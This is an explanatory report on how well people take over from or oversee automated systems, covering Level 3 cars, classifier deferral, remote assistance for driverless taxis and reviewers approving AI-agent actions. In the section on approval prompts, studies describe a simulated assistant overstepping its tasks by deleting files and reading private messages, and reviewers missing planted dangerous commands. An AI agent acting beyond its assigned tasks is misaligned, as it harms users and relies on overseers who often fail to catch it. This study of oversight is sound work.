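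Simulated customers usually make the agent's job too easy. Zhou and colleagues found that they give more details at once than real people do, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely lose patience. Of the messages real people sent, 29 per cent were short, compared with 1 per cent for a simulator based on GPT-4o. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

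The error can also go the other way. The agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with US participants on tasks it never completed with a simulated customer, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent. The first difference is weak evidence because Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks by their simulated results, and a success rate of zero could only stay the same or rise with real people.

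Their finding about different groups of speakers is more useful to a tester. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20 percentage points instead of 12. Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24 per cent of those with people. Developers who relied on the simulation might spend their time fixing the wrong faults.

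#### Users who leave, and users who object

A handover can fail because the person never responds, and simulated users are especially poor at imitating people who lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At selected points, a language model wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the real one. The model imitated eventual buyers well, but only 13.5 per cent of the messages it wrote for non-buyers showed resistance, compared with 25.1 per cent of their real messages. Telling the model that the customer could be uninterested or impatient mostly shifted the error from non-buyers to buyers.

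Simulated users may also be too good at noticing mistakes. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated replies in 1,777 chatbot conversations. When the chatbot endorsed a user's statement that another model judged to be wrong, 12 per cent of real users objected. A GPT-based simulator objected in 58 per cent of these cases, often disputing the opinion it was supposed to express. If a company used this simulator to test whether people would catch an AI system's errors before approving its work, the human check would look far more effective than it is.

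Huang's figures rely on a language model to judge what was wrong, and the conversations were not a controlled experiment. Two Claude models resembled people more closely than the other simulators did in how their objections changed when the chatbot disagreed with them, although they objected too often overall. Because the simulators differed, Huang recommends checking each one separately.

#### Can better simulators close the gap?

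Some simulated users are already hard to tell from people. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators compared real and simulated users in pairs and picked the simulated one as real in 46 per cent of 312 judgements, which is not reliably different from guessing. But the annotators were judging how realistic the conversations looked, and a simulated user can write convincingly while approving things that a real programmer would reject.

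Changing the simulator's instructions has had limited success. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. New prompts changed statistics like this, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Retraining the model closed the gap. Another approach is to combine simulators that behave differently. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators and found that combining complementary ones came closer to the range of real behaviour than using each alone. Developers still need data from real people to check whether either approach has worked.

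### The case for substitutes

For rare and dangerous events, a model may be the only option. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) created 500,000 simulated encounters to compare two versions of TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system. The *risk ratio* is the risk of a near collision with TCAS divided by the risk without it. If both pilots responded, the newer version reduced this ratio from 1.61 to 1.59 per cent. No trial with pilots could measure such a small difference. Like scripted tests, simulated encounters are also easy to rerun after every software change.

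Trials with people have their own distortions. Participants know that researchers are watching, as Martens and Zhang point out, and a short session gives them little time to become bored or complacent. The people in the τ-bench experiments were also playing a part. Chen objects that a participant paid to book a flight never really decides not to fly. Some real customers would give up or phone the airline instead, so the agent's success rate in service may also differ from the 63.6 per cent that Zhou and colleagues measured.

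Cost is a stronger argument for substitutes in a trial like the lorry manufacturer's than in many tests of AI systems. Kirk and colleagues paid their 530 participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, about £5,500 in total. Staff and software cost extra, but a company that releases an AI agent to millions of users can afford a trial of this size.

### Dividing the work

Models are most useful for choosing which cases to test with people. The lorry manufacturer could simulate 100,000 approaches to roadworks with different speeds, traffic and driver response times. In some, almost any driver would get through safely, and in others even an instant response would come too late. The manufacturer can redesign the system to deal with the latter without recruiting anyone, and should reserve its human participants for cases where the outcome depends on what the driver does.

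People also have to supply the numbers in the models. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from a US alliance for drone research, describes flight tests with 137 pilots to measure how well they spotted other aircraft. The researchers used the results to update a standard formula, which in its simplest form is

*P*(spotted) = 1 − e^(−β*Q*).

*Q* is larger when the other aircraft looks bigger or stays in view longer, and β represents how attentively the pilot searches. With β estimated from real flights, the researchers could simulate thousands of encounters that would have been too dangerous to fly.

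For AI agents, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then testing with people on a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. The results with people can also be used to correct the estimate from simulated users. Suppose an agent succeeds in 78 per cent of 10,000 simulated conversations. People then repeat 200 of the tasks, and the agent succeeds in 64 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent when simulated users did the same tasks. Subtracting the 12-point difference from 78 gives a corrected estimate of 66 per cent.

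The simulation's value depends on how well it predicted which tasks would fail with human users. If the human and simulated results disagree on 28 per cent of the 200 tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 points, no better than the 200 human conversations would give on their own. If they disagree on only 14 per cent, the margin falls to about 5 points. A simulator with a realistic average may therefore add almost nothing if its individual predictions are poor, and Kirk and colleagues found simulated users weakest at individual predictions.

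Data from service can then reveal errors in both the models and the trials. IATA, the airlines' trade association, wants airlines to use their recorded flight data to monitor how pilots respond to TCAS advisories. These recordings can show how quickly a pilot responded, which is difficult to measure with a radar that updates every 4.6 seconds. Pilots' reports can help explain the results. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots tend to react better to real advisories if their instructors do not warn them before advisories in training.

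The lorry manufacturer could also compare takeover times in its customers' lorries with those from the trial. Suppose the median was four seconds in the trial and rises to six after a year of use. Drivers may have become less attentive, or they may have learned that a routine request leaves them time to finish a sentence. The manufacturer cannot tell which from the logs alone, so it should repeat the roadworks trial with drivers who have used the system for a year.

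## What happens when software hands a decision to a human reviewer?

When software hands a decision to a person, the person doesn't have to steer anything and often has more time than a lorry driver, who must act on a takeover request within seconds. A *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories, might leave an unclear X-ray to a doctor. An AI agent might ask its user for permission to delete a file, and a driverless taxi might ask someone in an office whether it can cross a junction.

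A scripted test of such a system presents a doubtful case, checks that a request appears on the reviewer's screen, and simulates a click on "approve" or "reject". This treats the reviewer's judgement as correct, but a real reviewer can click promptly and still be wrong. Whether reviewers can judge the case depends on the information in the request, how closely they read it and how many other requests they have to answer.

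### Leaving the hard cases to people

Engineers call it *deferral* when a classifier leaves a case to a person. In a simple version, the classifier gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and it defers whenever the score falls within a range that the designers have chosen. The accuracy of the classifier and the reviewers together is

(1 − *d*) × *M* + *d* × *R*,

where *d* is the share of cases deferred, *M* is the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *R* is the reviewers' accuracy on the cases they receive.

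*R* is the hardest of these to measure. A common shortcut is to assume that reviewers are as accurate on deferred cases as on others. Suppose a classifier defers 10 per cent of cases, is right on 95 per cent of the rest, and would have been right on half of the deferred ones. Without deferral, its accuracy would be 90.5 per cent. If reviewers are right on 95 per cent of the deferred cases, deferral raises the total to 95 per cent. If they are right on 62 per cent, the total is 91.7 per cent, and most of the expected benefit is lost.

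More careful designers use answers that people have already given to the same cases. But those people worked alone and did not know that a classifier had deferred the case. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether this matters by asking people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. On the photographs used to set up the deferral, the classifier was right 97.2 per cent of the time and individual volunteers 96.1 per cent.

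The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each one 80 photographs that the classifier had deferred. Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time when they saw no message about the AI, and 61.9 per cent of the time when a message said that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they realised that the photograph was difficult and looked more closely.

Showing people the classifier's guess made them less accurate on average. When they saw only the guess and it was wrong, they were right 41.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Photographs that were difficult for the classifier tended to be difficult for people too, so people were least sure when the guess was most likely to mislead them.

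The fall from 96 to about 60 per cent overstates how much harder deferred cases are. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly half, and the participants were not the volunteers who had labelled the originals. The comparison between messages is more reliable because every participant saw every message. It shows that changing the wording can alter *R* even when the cases stay the same.

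#### Clinicians who missed more treatments

A message that helps in one task may do harm in another. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases from a real hospital and asked them to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

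| Decisions on conditions where the AI was wrong or deferred | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. That could not have happened to Bondi's participants, because they answered only one question about each photograph.

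Every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed to the change. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so it is weak evidence that practice solves the problem.

#### A lopsided pile of cases

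Deferral also changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. One class made up only 3 per cent of the training examples. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred 38 to 48 per cent of those in the rare class.

In one study of how a lopsided mix affects people, 226 participants sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". They recognised 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when these made up half the pictures, but only 62 per cent when they made up nine-tenths. They also recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth galaxies when those were in the majority. People who switched after giving the same answer many times in a row were more often wrong, possibly because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves.

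Nobody told the participants what mix of cases to expect, and they got no feedback. A radiologist who reviewed deferred X-rays every day would probably learn the mix, and might then have the opposite problem of overlooking rare cases, which earlier researchers found among airport baggage screeners. Either way, a trial that uses a balanced set of cases will measure the wrong *R*. Testers need the cases that the classifier would defer in actual use, in their real proportions and with the final wording of the message.

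### What does an approval prove?

AI agents hand over decisions far more often than most classifiers, because they may need permission for each step. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, for a long time asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic warns in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts.

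That figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous. A careful user who rejects every dangerous command, along with 2 per cent of the safe ones, approves

0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 97 per cent.

A user who rejects 3 per cent of prompts at random without reading them also approves 97 per cent, including nearly all the dangerous ones. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read some requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a routine command rarely gives them a reason to object.

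The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped receiving requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, citing an Anthropic study, that new users automatically approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions.

To distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, testers have to plant errors whose correct answers they know. They must also count how often people reject harmless requests, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Three studies from 2026 planted errors in the work of AI agents:

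- Anthropic hired testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran.
- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond the tasks it had.
- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not detect.

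| Study | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people without a software background | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Two hidden defects each | 39% |

All three results show that people often approve something they should have stopped. The percentages can't be used to rank the reviewers, because some errors were much easier to see than others.

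#### Fifty prompts later

Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3 per cent of prompts that ordinary users reject. If the testers rejected safe commands about as often, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones by then.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that it had allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to just under 90 per cent. This is good evidence that constant prompting protects people poorly, but the exact rate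 may not apply to programmers working on their own code.

Since August 2026, the automatic check has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This handover is different because a user who has not looked at the session for an hour must suddenly judge an agent that keeps attempting actions flagged as risky. Anthropic's experiment with constant prompts does not show how well people would do this.

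#### Eight seconds per decision

Yan's participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Those who reviewed each action individually took an average of 142 seconds for all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. They allowed 94 per cent of the actions that the tasks required.

Some of the actions they allowed were arguably harmless. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. Excluding that action raises the share blocked from 60 to 68 per cent. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

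Yan's study gives little support for the idea that people make fewer mistakes when they get fewer requests, at least over a short session. For a second group, a language model approved eight of the required actions and passed the other ten requests, including all seven planted errors, to the participants. They blocked 54 per cent of the errors, slightly fewer than those who saw all 18 requests.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules. Each participant then received about 11 requests, but the participants and their rules together blocked only 40 per cent of the planted errors. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. However, the groups were small, and Yan recruited some of the third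 group later, without random assignment.

#### Confident and wrong

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the checks passed even when the code was wrong. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed few of the mistakes.

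Working time was a better sign of whether participants had found the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference must come from repairing the defect after finding it, so requiring everyone to spend 11 minutes would not necessarily help. Skill also mattered. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

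An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Programmers who had just seen the checks fail caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but the result is a reason to be cautious about planting several errors in one session, because the first may change how people look for the next. Programmers also did better in the second half of the study, after the researchers had shown them which of their first solutions were wrong.

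A better display may make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. Twelve participants found errors faster with it than with the old display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, a moderate gain in accuracy could easily go undetected. But a company that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new display a clear success.

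### Coming back to half-finished work

An agent may work for an hour before it needs an answer, and by then its user is probably doing something else. Like a driver who has been playing a game in an automated car, a user who has turned to another task hasn't been following what the system was doing.

In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. Participants found the agent's record of steps and screenshots long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, when the browser showed only two.

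More information can also confuse people if they do not know what it is. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes participants who struggled to follow a web page and the agent's messages at the same time. One mistook a technical description of the page for the agent's reasoning and then misdescribed what the agent had done.

A useful handover note would at least tell the reviewer what the agent was trying to do, what it has changed and what it needs now. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, adds that users care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened.

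An automatic log may not contain all the information a reviewer needs. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, studied 13 unfinished tasks that each had a system log and a report from the person doing the work. The log was precise but did not record the person's intentions, while the person could omit or misremember facts in the report. Combining the two preserved more useful information than either alone. Comparing them fact by fact also introduced much less false information than asking a language model to summarise both.

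Bishop and colleagues scored the notes against the true state of each task, but nobody used the notes to resume the work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tested this with AI agents as the successors. A full record of the previous agent's work reduced the median number of steps they took by 57 to 59 per cent, and shorter notes reduced it by 20 to 46 per cent. The effect on how many tasks they solved was smaller and less consistent. A person might benefit more from the short notes, because people read a full record far more slowly than a language model does.

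*Omo* (2026) describes a planned experiment with a stricter test for human successors. Participants will learn about a few small projects, then return to them after a short pause and again the next day. While they are away, an agent will ask a question, leave a repair unfinished or make an unexpected change. To pass, a participant must say what the work was meant to achieve, describe what has changed and give the agent a sensible next instruction. Unlike a count of correct clicks, this test would expose someone who approves the right action by luck.

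### When every vehicle asks at once

A trial that gives a reviewer one request at a time can measure how long the answer takes, but not how long a request waits before anybody looks at it. The time condition needs another term for this wait, *W*:

*W* + *N* + *U* + *C* + *A* ≤ *H* − *L*

Suppose 100 driverless taxis each ask for help twice an hour, and a remote assistant takes 30 seconds on average to answer a request. One assistant can clear 120 requests an hour, so three can clear 360. They receive 200, which keeps them busy a little over half the time. If the requests arrive independently and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about seven seconds.

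Then something causes each taxi to ask 20 times an hour, so that requests arrive at a rate of 2,000 an hour. After ten minutes, 333 requests have arrived and the assistants have cleared 60. A new request joins a queue of 273 and waits

273/360 hours ≈ 46 minutes.

Each answer still takes 30 seconds, so a test of a single handover would give the same result as before. Just keeping up with the requests would take 17 assistants.

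A queue of 273 is nearly three requests per taxi, which is possible only if taxis keep sending requests before earlier ones are answered. If each taxi stops until it gets its answer, the queue cannot exceed 100. The three assistants together answer six requests a minute, so once the queue settles, each taxi gets an answer about every 16.7 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes before it needs help again and waits for the other 13.7. That wait is shorter than 46 minutes, but about 82 of the 100 taxis are blocking the road at any moment.

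#### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power, and that several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

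According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. One stalled taxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also made it slower to answer the emergency services' hotline.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That experience did little to show how they would work in a large one. Planning for average demand works when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because their requests are spread over time, but a large power cut causes cars across the whole fleet to send requests at once.

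Outsiders cannot tell how many more assistants Waymo would have needed, because the company has not published the number of requests, the staffing that day or the waiting times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that these agents advise the cars but do not drive them. If every vehicle were on the road and each answer took 30 seconds, as in the example, a queue would start to grow once vehicles sent an average of more than 2.8 requests each per hour.

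Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests. It has also created a system for prioritising problems. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but the cars will make more of these decisions alone, and Waymo has to make sure those decisions are right.

A company could test its remote assistance before the next power cut by having a normal shift of assistants answer requests from a simulated fleet, with demand rising until the queue begins to grow. Some requests should come from junctions where the right answer is to wait, because assistants facing a queue of hundreds of cars may start to confirm every request.

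Programmers who supervise several agents can run into the same limit. If the agents finish ten tasks like those in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues every hour, the programmer has six minutes to review each one. That is close to the average of 5.8 minutes that participants spent when they missed the defect.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system.

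These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July. National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety laws.

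Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require a trial with people. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined in advance and allows tests in real-world conditions, but it does not explicitly require anyone to measure how well the overseers perform. A provider might therefore try to demonstrate effective oversight with a stop button, a warning about over-reliance and a training course.

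Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. Before seeing any deferred cases, the clinicians had to confirm that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, but they still missed more of the treatments that patients needed. To learn whether its overseers can catch the system's errors, a provider should give them cases with known errors and count how many they catch.

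## What do driving rules require, and should a car depend on a handover at all?

The rules for Level 3 cars are more precise than Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They set deadlines in seconds for several parts of a handover, though nearly all these deadlines apply to the car rather than the driver. The established international rule is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which authorities use to approve *automated lane keeping systems* before a model goes on sale. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an amendment history, the regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which rose to 130 km/h in January 2023.

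### From the request to a standstill

How early the car must issue a takeover request depends on the reason for it. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. A failure requires an immediate request. The regulation also requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition but, like SAE's taxonomy, gives no number.

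If the driver does nothing and the car has no severe failure, the fastest permitted sequence at 130 km/h is as follows.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, switches off any entertainment on its own displays and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning more insistent and adds a vibration or another warning the driver can feel |
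| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on and braking that should not exceed 4 m/s² |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill |

The last figure follows from the braking limit. A car that keeps travelling at 36.1 metres per second until the manoeuvre begins covers 361 metres in the first ten seconds. It then needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it must send the request at least 524 metres before a planned event. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

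Ten seconds is longer than most measured takeover times, but the regulation does not always guarantee it. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The failure may also leave it unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, so a prompt response from the driver could matter a great deal.

The car may not leave ordinary obstacles to the driver, however. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. In the earlier example of an obstacle 250 metres ahead at 130 km/h, about 35 per cent of drivers would have braked too late. A car that brakes as soon as it detects the obstacle needs only

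36.1²/(2 × 250) ≈ 2.6 m/s²,

about half the 5 m/s² above which the regulation classes braking as an emergency manoeuvre. Giving this job to the car removes the infeasible handover altogether, which is a better solution than a louder alarm or a faster driver.

### How the car checks that somebody can respond

The car must detect whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and it must send a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles. It also needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. Without them, it must warn the driver at once, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover.

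Together, these limits allow up to 55 seconds to pass before the car responds to a driver who loses consciousness just after it has registered two signs that the driver is available. The car may take up to 30 seconds to class the driver as unavailable, 15 more to issue the request and another 10 to begin the minimal risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost two kilometres in that time. A good camera may notice closed eyes much sooner, and the delay matters less while the automation is working well. But if a severe failure occurred during those 55 seconds, the driver would be unable to help.

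Availability is also a low standard. A driver absorbed in a game blinks and moves their head, so the car can correctly class them as available although they know nothing about the traffic. If the driver responds just by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation requires a separate check that they are attentive. The car may then hand over only if the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or if their head is mainly directed towards the driving task. This check prevents a handover to somebody who grabs the wheel while still reading, but it can't establish what the driver has understood. Volvo's track experiments showed that people can look at an obstacle and still hit it.

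Drivers can also end the automation in ways that do not require this check. They can press the dedicated button, or brake while holding the wheel. They can also override the car by steering, and the force and duration needed must vary with how attentive the driver is. Drivers need these options so they can act when they see a danger the car has missed, but the same options let a confused driver take control from a car that was handling the situation.

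### Tests that a tester can pass

The regulation's annexes require many track and road tests. In the driving tests, the car must keep its lane, stop for obstacles and cope with vehicles that cut in. The authority must also verify the handover functions.

| Handover function | What the person at the wheel has to do |
|---|---|
| Requests for planned events, unplanned events and failures | Wait for the request |
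| Escalating warnings and the minimal risk manoeuvre | Not respond |
| Request when the driver is absent or unbuckled | Leave the seat or undo the belt |
| Override and deactivation | Steer, brake, accelerate or use the button |
| Availability and attentiveness checks | Show or withhold the signs that the car looks for |

A test driver who knows the script can do all of this. The tests therefore check only the car, and the annexes do not require representative drivers. The pass criteria come only from the technical requirements, so a car can pass by escalating its warning within four seconds, whether or not an ordinary driver would understand it.

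The annex on the manufacturer's safety analysis gives testing with representative drivers ("real end users") as one example of suitable validation, but the manufacturer could choose other methods. The naive people that the road-test annex requires are the other road users, whose presence distinguishes a public road from a closed track.

The road tests last up to about 16 hours and use a car without faults. During them, a driver must override the system with the steering wheel and with each pedal. Roadworks, tunnels, toll stations and the end of a motorway are only recommended. If none of these occurs during the test, the manufacturer may supply documents instead, with the authority's agreement. The authority must also simulate a failure in at least one component, but it must not test several failures at once. A single fault can still set off several alerts, as the 737 MAX's sensor did, but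 the rules don't require testing ordinary drivers with such alerts before the car is approved.

This approach is defensible because approval tests need to give the same result in Germany and Japan, and a trial with 59 naive drivers would be hard to repeat for every software change. The regulation also expects manufacturers to show that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. That would be hard to show for a handover without data on how people respond. An authority that wanted a human-in-the-loop trial could therefore use the existing text to argue for one, but a less demanding authority could accept the manufacturer's analysis.

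### Newer rules in Geneva and Beijing

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving in general, including cars without a driver. One is a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can adopt into national law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The UN Regulation is not in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The global technical regulation has no automatic effect on drivers either, because each country must first decide how much of it to incorporate, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New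 United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

Both texts distinguish features that need a *fallback user*, a person who resumes control on request, from features that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that the car must verify the fallback user's readiness before transferring control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. Requiring this check before every transfer would be an improvement if it also covered transfers by the button and the brake, but its value would depend on what counts as "ready". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a late amendment concerning wording about a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving, so eye direction evidently remains part of the rules.

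The larger change is in the kind of proof required. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the forum the new rules rely less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. A manufacturer could include a large trial with naive drivers in its safety case, and monitoring could later show how handovers go on real roads. But without a fixed test, an authority has to notice when the evidence about drivers is missing. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

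China has gone further by making its own rules binding. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports that the country published GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026 to replace a voluntary standard from 2024. The industry ministry announced the new standard in early August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, except for automated parking, and requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver can take over. According to TechNode, it also covers human-machine interaction, notices to users and remote assistance. China's representative had told the UN working party that the national rules built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions.

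Manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). IGARR's *China* (2026), written before the final text was published, also lists an assessment of the safety case and conformity tests. Manufacturers could do all of this with company test drivers, but that would not be enough to test the monitoring requirement. An actor who closes their eyes on cue can show that the camera detects closed eyes, but not that drivers the system classes as able to take over can do so. To test that, testers would have to let the system classify naive drivers, send them a takeover request and compare each classification with what the driver did next.

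### Is Level 3 worth having?

Supporters of Level 3 argue that handovers can work if the driver gets enough notice and the car monitors the driver and stops by itself when the driver doesn't respond. Ford, General Motors and Honda have announced plans for Level 3 cars. The appeal is that a driver can read or answer messages on a long motorway journey, and the manufacturer does not have to automate every street at either end.

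Opponents hold that a car should never depend on a quick response from a driver who has been allowed to look away. They would rather develop full automation or assistance that the driver supervises constantly. Bainbridge took a similar view of process-plant failures that unfold within seconds.

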